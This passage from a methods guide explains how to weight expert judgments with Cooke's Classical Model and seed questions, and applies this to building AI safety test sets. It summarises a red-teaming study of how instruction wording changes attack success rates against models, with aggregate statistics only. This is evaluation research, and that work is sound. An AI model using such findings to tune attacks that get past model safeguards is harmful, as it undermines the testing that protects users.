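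A client who has paid for a panel of ten may find it hard to accept that some of its experts get zero weight. Cooke and Goossens would reply that an expert with zero weight adds little to what the others have contributed. Such experts can still affect the result, because everyone's answers help set the range of possible values for each question. In a study of ice sheets that Hanea and Nane examined, only two experts had any weight, but removing one of the others from the panel lowered the calibration score of the combined answers from 0.7 to 0.3.

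Finally, the organiser uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for each question of interest. Suppose the question is how many of a thousand people who accidentally take a double dose of a certain medicine will need hospital care. The nurse gives a 30% chance that more than 50 will, and the pharmacist gives a 5% chance. The weighted average is 0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 5%, or 15%. The toxicologist's estimate could change this figure by at most about 0.02 percentage points.

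The organiser averages the experts' distributions rather than their three numbers because this preserves their disagreement. If one expert answers 5, 15 and 25 and an equally weighted colleague answers 40, 50 and 60, averaging the numbers gives a 90% range from 22.5 to 42.5, yet each expert sees only about a one-in-eight chance that the truth is in that range. Averaging the distributions gives one cluster of probability around 15 and another around 50.

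The Classical Model also has a version in which an expert's weight changes from question to question. It uses the information score for each question instead of the average, so experts who know little about a topic can reduce their own influence by giving a wider range. This works only if they can tell which topics they know little about. Cooke says anecdotal evidence suggests they get better at recognizing this with training.

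### What makes a good seed question

The scores are only as good as the seeds. Hanea and Nane sort seeds by subject and by timing. The best ones come from the same field as the questions of interest and have answers that do not exist yet, so that nobody can look them up:

| | Answer arrives after the experts reply | Answer already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Same field as the questions of interest | Most desirable | Reasonable |
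| Neighbouring field | Reasonable | Last resort |

Hanea and Nane give the example of a panel that meets in November to estimate how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. If the World Health Organization will publish recent vaccination figures in December, those figures make ideal seeds. When no such report is due, organisers often use confidential data. For example, they can use unpublished records of *Salmonella* outbreaks in Dutch provinces to test experts who will estimate future cases in the same provinces. If the experts will estimate cases for the whole European Union, Hanea and Nane would class the same records as data from a neighbouring field.

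Sometimes seed questions can only be drawn from a neighbouring field. One panel had to estimate how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect. There were no data on that combination, so the organisers wrote seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

General-knowledge questions are a poor substitute for seed questions from an expert's own field. Cooke and Goossens cite research in which performance on almanac questions, such as the population of a city, did not predict performance in the expert's field. Seed questions from the right field can also fail. The organisers of a space debris study asked experts how many tracked fragments had entered orbit in various years between 1961 and 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers varied almost at random.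 Cooke and Goossens consider these questions an unsuccessful choice because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply.

It is just as important that the experts do not already know the answers, because the method tests how well people describe their uncertainty and does not work when they have none. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), a study that drew on experts from the metals industry and universities, points out that a perfect expert would get a lower calibration score than a less certain colleague whose true values fell in the four bins in the right proportions. Suppose the nurse had looked up all 20 answers and put a tiny range around each. Every true value would fall inside its range, and even if the values split evenly between the two middle bins, the nurse's score would drop from 1 to 0.24. If the nurse gave each correct answer as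 the exact median, all 20 would count in the same bin, and the score would be less than one millionth.

Hanea and Nane recommend that experts answer seed questions with existing answers while the organiser is present, by video call if necessary, and finish the questions of interest in their own time. Briefing documents must not contain the seed answers. A specialist who helps write the seed questions can't also be scored on them, so the organiser needs one or two specialists from outside the panel to help write them.

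Early guidance recommended eight to ten seed questions. Cooke says ten can reveal only large differences between experts, but accepts this because such differences are usually present. Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 when there are up to 35 questions of interest and the experts have a full day. More would be better statistically, but Cooke and Goossens find that experts tire after about two hours. They also estimate that a typical study takes one to three person-months, including the time spent developing seed questions.

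### Proposed seeds for a safety set

Organisers of AI safety sets could write seeds that meet these conditions without asking anyone to reveal something dangerous. The following are proposals, not established practice:

- **The share of held-out items that a named model fails.** The organiser sets aside 400 items on medicine doses, shows the experts a few similar ones, and asks what percentage of the 400 the model will get wrong. The organiser runs the model after the experts have answered.
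- **The share of practitioners who answer an item correctly.** Experts see a question about the maximum safe dose of a common drug and estimate what percentage of 200 hospital pharmacists will get it right. The organiser then surveys the pharmacists.
- **Figures that an official body is about to publish.** For a set on poisoning, these could be next month's calls to a poison centre, broken down by age or by medicine.
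- **The share of newly reported software flaws that get a fix within 30 days.** This would suit a panel on cyber misuse, and the answer comes from a public database a month later.

Each tests a somewhat different kind of knowledge, so the choice should depend on what the organiser wants from the expert. A pharmacist may know how often colleagues get a dose wrong but have little idea how often a chatbot does. The survey of practitioners would be a good test for someone who will estimate how hard items are for people. For someone who will estimate how often models fail, the organiser should use the held-out items.

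The held-out questions used to score experts need answers that don't depend on disputed judgments about harm. For example, a chatbot answer that recommends four times the maximum dose of a drug is wrong by any standard. But whether a chatbot was too casual about a patient's worries is a value judgment, and scoring experts on that question would give the highest scores to those who best predicted the organiser's opinion.

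Percentages of small groups also cause trouble, because the method assumes that the quantity can take any value in a range. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who has to say how many of ten coral reefs will become diseased. If the expert's median is one, the only lower number for the 5% value is zero, which implies a one-in-twenty chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. An organiser who asks how many of ten items a model will fail would have the same problem. With 400 items, the expert would have many more numbers to choose from.

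Hanea and Nane also recommend publishing all the questions afterwards so that others can check the scores. The items in a safety set often have to stay secret, but the organiser can publish a seed question such as "what percentage of these items will the model fail?" and its true value without releasing the items.

### Yes-or-no questions

Contributors have to check many facts that are not quantities, such as whether a dose in an answer key is above the licensed maximum or whether a piece of code would run. A version of the Classical Model exists for such questions, but Hanea and Nane say that it has had few applications and needs many more seed questions. They also advise against mixing questions about quantities with these other questions in one test.

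The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is simpler. The expert states a probability that the answer is yes. The organiser subtracts it from 1 if the answer is yes, or from 0 if it is no, and squares the difference. The expert's score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. An expert who always says 50% gets 0.25.

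Suppose two reviewers judge four statements about doses, of which all but the third are true:

| Statement | Truth | Cautious reviewer | Squared error | Certain reviewer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | No | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.12 | | 0.25 |

Both reviewers leaned the wrong way on the third statement and the right way on the other three. The reviewer who claimed certainty still scores no better than someone who answers 50% every time, because the formula penalises a confident mistake so heavily. A reviewer who is really 80% sure can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.20 by claiming to be certain.

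Four questions are far too few for a real test. If a reviewer gives 80% confidence each time and is right 80% of the time, luck will typically move their average score by about 0.05 over 25 questions, and by about half that over 100. The reviewers also need to answer the same questions, or the one with the easier batch will look better.

Cooke objects to using this family of scores to choose or weight experts. One reason is that an expert who gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that the 50% was wrong. Cooke also describes two weather forecasters who use the same probabilities equally often, in which the very badly calibrated forecaster gets a better score than the perfectly calibrated one.

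For example, suppose both forecasters give a 60% chance of rain on fifty days and a 40% chance on another fifty. For the calibrated one, it rains on 30 of the 50 days given 60% and 20 of the 50 days given 40%, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. For the other, it rains on all of the days given 60% and none of the days given 40%, which gives a score of 0.16. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, but it rains on exactly the days when the forecast is above 50%.

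How much this objection matters depends on how the organiser will use the answers. If the probabilities will be used to calculate risk, calibration is essential and Cooke's concern is justified. For checking answer keys, the organiser mostly needs to know whether a reviewer's probability is above or below 50%, so it is an advantage that the Brier score rewards people who can tell true statements from false ones.

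### Seeds that share a cause

The Classical Model's p-value depends on the seeds being independent, and they often aren't. Suppose all 20 seeds had been about calls to poison centres in 20 regions during the same month, and a contaminated medicine had pushed up hospital visits everywhere. The nurse's range for each region could have been reasonable. But if six of the true values were above the nurse's ranges, eleven between the median and the top, three between the bottom and the median, and none below, the nurse's calibration score would be about 0.0002, because the formula would count the effects of one unexpected event as many separate mistakes.

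Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts, about 5% of whom should score below 0.05. Roughly that share did when the seeds were independent, but the share rose as high as 68% in the most extreme setting, which had 100 strongly dependent seeds. The worst result was about 25% with 20 dependent seeds and 14% with ten, so the problem is smaller in studies of the usual size but still serious.

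Adding more seeds of the same kind makes the error worse, because each one adds less new evidence than the formula assumes. Calleo shows that if the surprises in every pair of seeds have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds can be worth more than about 15 independent ones. Adding experts with similar training to a panel has the same effect.

The remedy is to divide the number of seeds by a design effect, the survey statistics term for how much the dependence inflates random variation. With a design effect of 1.6, 20 seeds provide as much information as 12.5 independent ones. The simplest correction divides *T* by 1.6 too. The toxicologist's *T* falls from 20.43 to 12.77, and the calibration score rises 37-fold, from 0.00014 to about 0.005, which is still very poor. If everyone's score were corrected this way, the toxicologist's weight would be only about 0.007. The pharmacist's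 would rise from 0.60 to about 0.65, and the nurse's would fall to about 0.35.

The design effect in this example is realistic. Calleo estimated the dependence among seeds in three published studies, whose seeds mostly covered the same kinds of quantity in several regions and periods. The 21 seeds on political violence were worth about 11 independent ones, the 18 on terrorism and conflict about 13, and the 20 on oil and economic growth about 11. These estimates depend on assumptions about which seeds resemble each other. Under other reasonable assumptions, the political violence seeds were worth between 8 and 15.

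Even after the correction, none of the three panels scored well as a whole. All 15 experts whom Calleo scored on political violence had started below 0.001, and only one came close to 0.05 afterwards. The correction can change whether an individual passes, though. One expert on terrorism rose from 0.015 to 0.079, which would pass a cut-off of 0.05. But the corrected score varied from 0.017 to 0.145 depending on the assumptions, so it is weak evidence about that person either way.

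When nearly all the true values fall on the same side of the experts' medians, the experts may have been unlucky together or may have shared a mistaken belief, and no formula can remove this ambiguity. Cooke and Goossens describe a study of how fast radioactive particles settle on surfaces, in which 13 of the 14 true values were above the medians of the panel's plain average. One of the eight experts still got a calibration score of 0.52, which suggests that the others could have done better. But there was only one set of measurements, and the scores alone can't settle the question. Calleo recommends looking for outside information, such as how much the same quantities varied together in the past.

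A correction that reduces the penalty for bad luck will also reduce it for some real overconfidence. In one set of simulations with strongly dependent seed questions, 76% of the badly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on the uncorrected score, compared with 56% on a corrected version. The corrected weights didn't produce better combined estimates either. An organiser therefore has more to gain from choosing varied seed questions than from correcting the scores afterwards.

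For a safety set, the greatest danger is probably a batch of seeds about a single model. If the developer changes the model's refusal behaviour shortly before the test, its failure rate could move in the same direction on every topic, and every expert would look bad at once. The organiser can reduce this risk by using models from several developers and mixing these seeds with practitioner surveys and official figures. Recording the model, topic and date of each seed takes little effort and lets an analyst estimate the dependence between seeds later. Older studies sometimes made a rough allowance for this dependence. When Cooke and Goossens compared a panel on Dutch flood defences with other panels, they counted its 47 seeds as 10, because many were repeated measurements for the same estimate.

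### From one task to another

The Classical Model depends on the assumption that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions of interest. Cooke and Goossens ask the client whether an expert who was overconfident and far from the truth on the seeds should have as much influence as one who did well. It is hard to say yes if the seeds resemble the questions of interest, but the case for unequal weights gets weaker as the resemblance fades. Whether the weights improve results, even in favourable conditions, is a separate question with its own evidence.

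Hanea and Nane want seed questions to have exactly the same format as the questions of interest, and see no reason to believe that good performance on one type of task carries over to another. They cite two studies that compared how well experts stated ranges for single quantities with how well they judged the dependence between quantities. Experts who were better at one tended to be worse at the other. Hanea and Nane add that nobody yet knows how well experts can extend their knowledge to neighbouring fields.

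The pharmacist's score is therefore a reason to give her more weight when the panel estimates how many people a double dose will harm, but a much weaker reason to let her write the items. Writing questions that expose a chatbot's mistakes is a different skill, and the organiser would have to test it with trial items.

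## Whether performance weights beat equal weights

If doing well on seed questions is a sign of skill, performance weights should give better estimates than equal weights. Cooke and Goossens tested this in their 2008 review of 45 studies. They combined each panel's answers to its seed questions once with performance weights and once with equal weights, then multiplied each result's calibration and information scores to get a combined score. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues count those 45 studies with 33 later ones and report that performance weights did better than equal weights in 76 of the 78.

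Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation: using the classical model to validate experts' judgments*, describe a later study in which nine experts estimated how much damage invasive species had done in the American Great Lakes. The experts also answered thirteen seed questions about figures that government agencies had not yet published, such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006. Performance weighting gave all the weight to two of the experts. Their combined answers had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for the equally weighted average of all nine. Both methods gave similar best estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

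The two experts were picked using the same answers that produced the score of 0.93, so the score doesn't show that they would do best on new questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, therefore asked how the weights perform on questions that weren't used to set them.

The ideal test would use the questions of interest, but organisers usually consult experts because nobody can observe the answers to them. According to Colson and Cooke's 2018 paper, the answers later became available in only two of the 45 early studies and in none of the 33 later ones. Researchers have therefore set the weights using some of the seed questions, whose answers are known, and tested the weights on the rest.

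### Holding back some of the seeds

Clemen tested performance weights by holding back one seed question at a time. They beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies tested this way, according to Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. If each method were equally likely to win each study, performance weights would win at least 9 about one time in five. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the test to 40. Some of their figures differ greatly from the published ones, which raises doubts about their code.

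Cooke objects that holding back one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so each gets half the weight, and together they give tails a 50% chance. If the analyst holds back one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. That expert then gets four times the weight, which lowers the panel's chance of tails to 32%, even though the held-back toss is a tail. Holding back a head likewise lowers the panel's chance of heads to 32%.

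The bias is real, but the example exaggerates it by using two experts with opposite views and a simpler weighting rule than Cooke's. The example also suggests a weakness in performance weights, since they can depend heavily on a single seed question. Colson and Cooke say that removing one seed can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more, so replacing one question could change the weights considerably.

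Holding back larger groups of seeds avoids most of this problem. Colson and Cooke report that Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, took the 13 panels with at least 16 seeds, set weights on each half of the seeds, and tested them on the other half. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

Colson and Cooke's own test covered the 33 later studies. They used about 80% of each study's seeds to set the weights and the other 20% to test them. They tried every split (45 for a study with ten seeds), averaged the scores, and found performance weights ahead in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this favourable would occur about one time in a thousand. The choice of 80% matters somewhat, since averaging over every size of split gives 23 wins, a result that would occur about one time in fifty. But Colson and Cooke have a good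 reason to prefer 80%, because weights based on most of the seeds resemble those a real study would use.

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) expanded the collection to 49 studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 42. Such counts treat the studies as independent, which is doubtful. Six of the studies concern grants to enrol children in health insurance, and performance weights won all six in the 2017 test. Counting these as a single win would leave 21 wins in 28 for that test, which chance alone would still produce less than 1% of the time.

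Counting wins makes the typical advantage of performance weights look much larger than it is. In the 33 studies, the combined score for performance weights was on average 3.4 times the score for equal weights on the original seeds, but only 1.4 times on held-back seeds. In the Great Lakes study, the ratio fell from more than 10 to 1.02. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because two or three held-back seeds can't produce a very low calibration score.

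The remaining advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. Their information scores were about twice those of equal weights in the 33 studies, but their average calibration score on held-back seeds in the 49 studies was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. An organiser who cares mostly about ranges that contain the truth as often as they should has no reason in these results to prefer performance weights.

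The advantage also depends on having a well-calibrated expert on the panel. In the 33 studies, it averaged 1.54 to one when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.14 to one otherwise. The number of experts and the number of seeds made no clear difference. Performance weights did worst in a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, where the best expert scored only 0.03 and equal weights did better at every split size.

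Even when the method works on average, a particular set of weights may be unreliable. Cooke and colleagues discuss a 2018 ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seeds. They calculated the weights using each of the 560 possible groups of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them had weights ranging from zero to 100%, depending on which three seeds were left out.

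### When only a best estimate is needed

Cooke and colleagues also measured how close the panels' best estimates were to the truth. They compared three methods with a very simple one, the plain average of the experts' medians. They report the ratio of the distances from the truth, so "58% closer" means that the plain average of medians was typically 1.58 times as far away. The last column converts this into the more familiar reduction in error:

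| Method | Reported improvement over the plain average of medians | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the performance-weighted distribution | 58% | 37% |
| Performance-weighted average of the medians | 43% | 30% |
| Median of the equally weighted distribution | 29% | 22% |

The last row shows that much of the improvement comes from averaging the experts' whole distributions and then taking the median, which requires no seeds. The best performance-weighted method reduces error by only about 18% compared with that. Cooke and colleagues don't describe holding back any seeds for this comparison either, so the gain on new questions is probably smaller.

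Averaging experts' numbers and averaging their distributions can give very different results when estimates are skewed. Suppose a pharmacist's median is 1 hospital visit per thousand users and a nurse's is 9, and each thinks the truth could easily be three times higher or lower. The average of their medians is 5. The median of their averaged distributions is 3, because each distribution has a long tail of high values and most of its probability lies lower down. Averaging the experts' numbers is also a poor way to build ranges. Among the 33 later studies, it gave a calibration score below 0.05 in 18, while the lowest score for equally weighted distributions was 0.04.

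The evidence on best estimates is otherwise mixed. In the Great Lakes study the choice of weights hardly changed them, and in the study of Dutch office rents equal weights came slightly closer. But Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani of 75 million predictions of held-back seeds, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth 74% of the time. These predictions reuse the questions from 62 studies in different combinations, so they contain far less evidence than their number suggests. The 74% figure also doesn't measure how much closer the performance-weighted median came. Performance weights probably improve best estimates a little on average, but equal weights do well enough that the difference may not justify writing seeds.

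### Whether a few seeds can tell experts apart

The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit, because expertise is so hard to measure reliably. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) report in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* that Bolger and Rowe consider ten seeds too few to show whether an expert is calibrated. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments. Clemen also thought the method probably needs more than ten seeds.

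A simple calculation shows how far this objection goes. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges really do contain the truth 90% of the time, while a weaker expert's contain it less often. If the seeds are independent, the weaker expert will do at least as well as the better one this often:

| How often the weaker expert's ranges contain the truth | With 10 seeds | With 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | 25% |
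| 70% | 19% | 7% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.2% |

Ten seed questions are nearly useless for ranking two fairly good experts, as Bolger and Rowe would expect, but they work quite well for identifying an expert whose ranges miss the true answer half the time.

Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that the two critics had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform. In the 33 later studies from those data, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. However, the score magnifies differences between experts. The toxicologist missed eight more true values out of 20 than the nurse did, which was enough to make the nurse's score about 7,000 times the toxicologist's.

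Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts could be due to luck. For each seed in a study, they randomly reassigned the experts' answers to imaginary experts, and they repeated this 1,000 times. If the real experts differed only by luck, their scores should have looked like the shuffled ones. The real panel's average calibration score was in the top 5% of the shuffled results in 20 of the 49 studies, while chance alone would produce two or three. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at answering seeds.

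An organiser can accept that some experts are better than others and still use equal weights, because ten seeds may not identify the better ones. Cooke and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that equal weighting rests on the false assumption that experts are interchangeable. Bolger and Rowe answered Cooke with *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), arguing in the subtitle that only experimental evidence will settle the usefulness of unequal weights. An experiment could, for example, vary how closely the seeds resemble the questions of interest. The studies in Cooke's collection can't test this well, because they almost always lack answers to the questions of interest.

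Performance weights had a modest advantage over equal weights in a test in ecology. Hemming and colleagues reused the answers that eight groups gave to 13 questions in the Great Barrier Reef study. The typical group's 90% ranges contained 85% of the true values with either kind of weights, but the performance-weighted ranges were narrower by about a tenth of the full spread of answers. With some versions of the weights, though, a few groups' best estimates were less accurate than those of a typical individual. The researchers stress that performance weights don't guarantee an improvement. They set and tested the weights on the same 13 questions, which favours performance weights.

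Similar benefits may be possible without seeds. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, treat the experts' numbers as noisy evidence about one underlying distribution, and estimate its centre and spread. They tested this on the 45 early studies, scoring each method by how much probability it placed close to the true value. They found a 99.9% probability that their method is better on average than equal weights, but only a 66% probability that it is better than the Classical Model, so it roughly matched the Classical Model without using seeds. They held back one seed at a time, so Cooke's objection about bias applies and the Classical Model may deserve a somewhat better result.

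Discussion is an alternative to weighting. Williams and colleagues compared equal weights, the Classical Model and the discussion-based Sheffield protocol in an elicitation for a clinical trial on motor neurone disease. All three outperformed the individual experts, and the Sheffield protocol did best. A single elicitation can't show which method is best in general.

### Choosing a method for a small panel

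A team building a safety set might have 5 to 15 contributors and 10 to 20 seed questions. The published comparisons come from other fields, so applying them to AI safety is an inference. The choices below apply only to estimates of quantities, not to harm verdicts or item writing.

| Situation | Choice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The team needs ranges, has at least 15 varied seeds from the same field, and at least two contributors score above 0.05 | Use performance weights if they also win on held-back seeds | Evidence that the method works on average; the minimum numbers are a judgment |
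| The team has about ten seeds, and one or two contributors do very badly | Drop them and weight the others equally | Inference |
| The team needs only best estimates, or its seeds are few or from another field | Use equal weights and average the distributions | Evidence for averaging distributions; mixed evidence on weights |
| Nobody does well on the seeds | Use equal weights for now, and retrain or replace contributors | Inference, with some support from the panels whose best expert did poorly |

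The check on held-back seeds takes little extra work. With 15 seeds, a computer can quickly try all 455 ways to set the weights with 12 and test them on the other three. Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weights may be better when performance weights win on the original seeds but lose on held-back ones. The team should also look at how much each person's weight changes between splits. If someone goes from no weight to all of it, as in the ice sheet study, the team has little reason to trust that person's final weight.

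Identifying experts who clearly fail takes less evidence from the seeds than weighting everyone by performance. The comparisons above didn't test dropping only those experts, but the approach follows from what ten seeds can and can't show. A well-calibrated expert who gives 90% ranges has only about a 0.2% chance of missing five or more of ten true values, so the team could drop anyone who misses that many. This rule would catch about 62% of experts whose ranges contain the truth only half the time. Dropping anyone who misses seven or more of 20 seeds would catch 94% of those weak experts, with about the same chance of wrongly dropping a good one. Both rules would be less reliable if the seeds shared a cause.

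A calibration score of 0.05 would be too strict a cutoff for dropping experts. Only 87 of the 320 experts Colson and Cooke scored in 2018 passed it. At that rate, a panel of ten would shrink to about three, and a panel of five would have about a one-in-five chance of losing every member. An expert the team drops from the estimates may still be a good item writer or reviewer.

Whether performance weights are worth the effort depends mainly on how much work the seeds take. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about the reef whose answers would be known within three to six months, even though scientists monitor it closely. A safety team can get some answers much faster by running a model on held-out items. If each seed takes half a day to find, write and have an outside specialist check, 15 seeds take about eight working days. Twelve contributors who each spend 90 minutes answering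 them add another 18 hours. These times are assumptions. The team also needs somebody who understands the statistics, and Cooke and colleagues consider finding that person the hardest part.

From those eight days of work, the team can mostly expect narrower ranges, which are valuable only if they could change a decision. Suppose a developer will withdraw a medical chatbot if more than 20% of its answers about overdoses contain a dangerous error. If equal weights give a range of 2% to 30% and performance weights give 4% to 15%, the seeds could affect the decision. If the two ranges are 1% to 8% and 2% to 5%, the developer would keep the chatbot either way, and the team would do better to spend the eight days writing items.

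A team that can't justify a full set of seeds can still average the contributors' distributions instead of their medians, which takes almost no extra work. It can also use ten seeds to check the panel as a whole. If five of the ten true values fall outside the panel's combined 90% ranges, the team knows to treat the panel's other estimates with caution, even if it can't tell which contributors are responsible.

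## Deciding who writes which items

A pharmacist who does well on seed questions may still write poor items, because seed questions don't test whether she can think of a way a chatbot could hurt someone, word the request as a real user would, or write a rubric that two strangers would apply the same way.

Suppose the pharmacist writes the item "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?" Her answer key is right, but almost any current chatbot would pass. A nurse who works on a helpline might instead write, "I've had flu sachets every four hours, and two paracetamol when my head gets bad. What can I take to sleep?" Many flu sachets contain paracetamol, so this person may be close to an overdose without knowing it, and a good answer has to address that risk. The nurse's item is a much better test, but the nurse may need the pharmacist to work out how much is too much.

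An organiser can therefore give different parts of an item to different people. For *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) took 450 questions about online privacy, safety and security from Reddit posts, reworded them to protect the posters, and had experts write only the rubrics. This produces realistic requests, but only about problems that people discuss in public. Somebody still has to invent the requests for a set on weapons or child abuse.

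### A writing trial

The most direct way to find out who can write items is to ask each candidate to write a few. This trial is a proposal, because no published safety set seems to have selected its writers this way.

Each candidate writes six items under the same instructions. The organiser chooses the topics of two items, to compare everyone's work on the same subjects, and the candidate chooses the other four. The organiser removes the names, and two other candidates answer each item without seeing its answer key. They then read the key and review the item. If both reviewers' answers differ from the key, either the key has a mistake or the question is unclear.

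| Criterion | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Factual errors | A specialist from outside the trial checks each key against guidelines and counts the mistakes |
| Clarity | Two reviewers apply the rubric to the same chatbot answers, and the organiser counts how often they differ |
| Relevance to the hazard | Reviewers explain how a bad answer could lead to the harm, or say that it couldn't |
| Ability to tell models apart | The organiser runs the item on several models and checks whether some pass and others fail |

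Test designers often measure the last of these by correlating scores on one item with scores on all the others. When Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built the questionnaire in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, they dropped items for which this correlation was below 0.30, but they had 518 sets of answers. With only eight models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so it makes more sense for an organiser to count how many of a writer's six items split the models than to judge any item by its correlation.

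How well a writer's items separate current models should carry the least weight of the criteria. An item on suicide that every current model handles well would still show if a future model had got worse, and an item that every model fails may be the most important one in the set. Rewarding writers for items that separate the models could also encourage trick questions.

Six items are enough to identify weak writers but not to rank good ones. If the organiser turns down anyone with factual errors in two or more of the six, a writer who makes errors in 10% of items would be rejected about 11% of the time, and one who makes errors in 40% about 77% of the time. A reviewer can correct a wrong dose in a minute but can't easily add imagination to a dull item. So if a candidate gets doses wrong but thinks of hazards that nobody else did, the organiser should probably keep that person and assign a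 careful reviewer.

The trial can also test reviewers if the organiser plants mistakes for them to find. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tried this on a cybersecurity expert who was reviewing twelve probability estimates. They falsified three of the estimates and the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that their process works as planned, at least for cyber risks. Three errors are weak evidence for this, since a reviewer who catches only half of all mistakes would catch all three one time in eight. An organiser who plants wrong doses in answer keys should plant more than three, and should also count how often each reviewer objects to correct keys.

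With twelve candidates, the trial produces 72 items and 144 reviews. If a review takes 15 minutes, each candidate spends three hours reviewing. The organiser should pay for that time. The best of the 72 items can go into the set.

### What writers are told

Candidates need identical instructions because the wording can affect what they produce. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in red-teaming, where people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, pay, examples and definitions of harm. Some instructions told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each.

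They then ran an experiment with five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers. They had a language model revise each set to ask for each of three types of harm at each of three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same language model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried these on five models.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Short and long instructions both led to higher success rates than medium ones. The effect of detail depended on the type of harm. Naming one specific harm gave the highest success rate for psychological harm (22.7%) but the lowest for physical harm (12.5%).

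These results are a weak guide to how people would behave, because the testers were language models. The figures for examples and definitions are also less reliable than 22,500 attacks would suggest, because whether a set of instructions included them depended only on which of the five originals it came from. Any other difference between the originals could explain those figures. A successful attack also isn't necessarily a good test item. The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that readers can't properly compare two sets of results without knowing what the testers were told.

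An organiser could run a better test on the real writers at almost no cost. A random half would get two sample items with their instructions, and the rest would get none. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example works by giving the attacker a pattern to imitate. If that is also true of people, the first group's items might be clearer but cover fewer hazards, and the organiser could judge whether the added clarity justified the narrower coverage.

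### How many items each hazard gets

Before assigning any writing, the organiser has to decide how many items each hazard needs. One approach is to multiply each hazard's likelihood by its severity and allocate items in proportion to the result. The panel can estimate the likelihoods using either equal or performance weights, but the severities are value judgments.

Suppose a team plans 300 items for a medical chatbot. It gives each of four hazards at least 30 items and divides the remaining 180 by risk. All the numbers here are invented:

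| Hazard | Cases per 10,000 conversations | Severity weight | Product | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that leads to an overdose | 3 | 1 | 3 | 60 |
| Missing an emergency | 6 | 1 | 6 | 90 |
| Missing a drug interaction | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 70 |
| Sending people to hospital needlessly | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 80 |

Needless hospital visits get more items than overdoses because they are more common. If the panel halved the severity weight for needless visits from 0.1 to 0.05, those visits would get 59 items instead of 80. The organiser should publish the weights, because a reader who disagrees with the 0.1 will also disagree with how the items are divided.

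The minimum of 30 items per hazard keeps each hazard's score reasonably precise. If a model fails 20% of the time on a hazard, its measured failure rate on 30 items will typically be off by about seven percentage points, and with fewer items the result would be too imprecise to be much use. If the team averages all 300 items, a hazard with 90 items counts three times as much toward the overall score as one with 30. Reporting a separate score for each hazard avoids this, and the team can then combine the scores using the weights it has chosen.

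Published sets divide their items in different ways. Meiklejohn and colleagues have 50 questions on each of nine topics, from scams to lost passwords, regardless of how much damage each one does. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) describe a set of 542 prompts that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer safe ones. They put 249 prompts in the most dangerous of three categories, even though they say it covers a tiny proportion of biological knowledge. That is reasonable for a set about catastrophes, where severity matters much more than how often the subject comes up.

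### Borrowing estimates from the Delphi study

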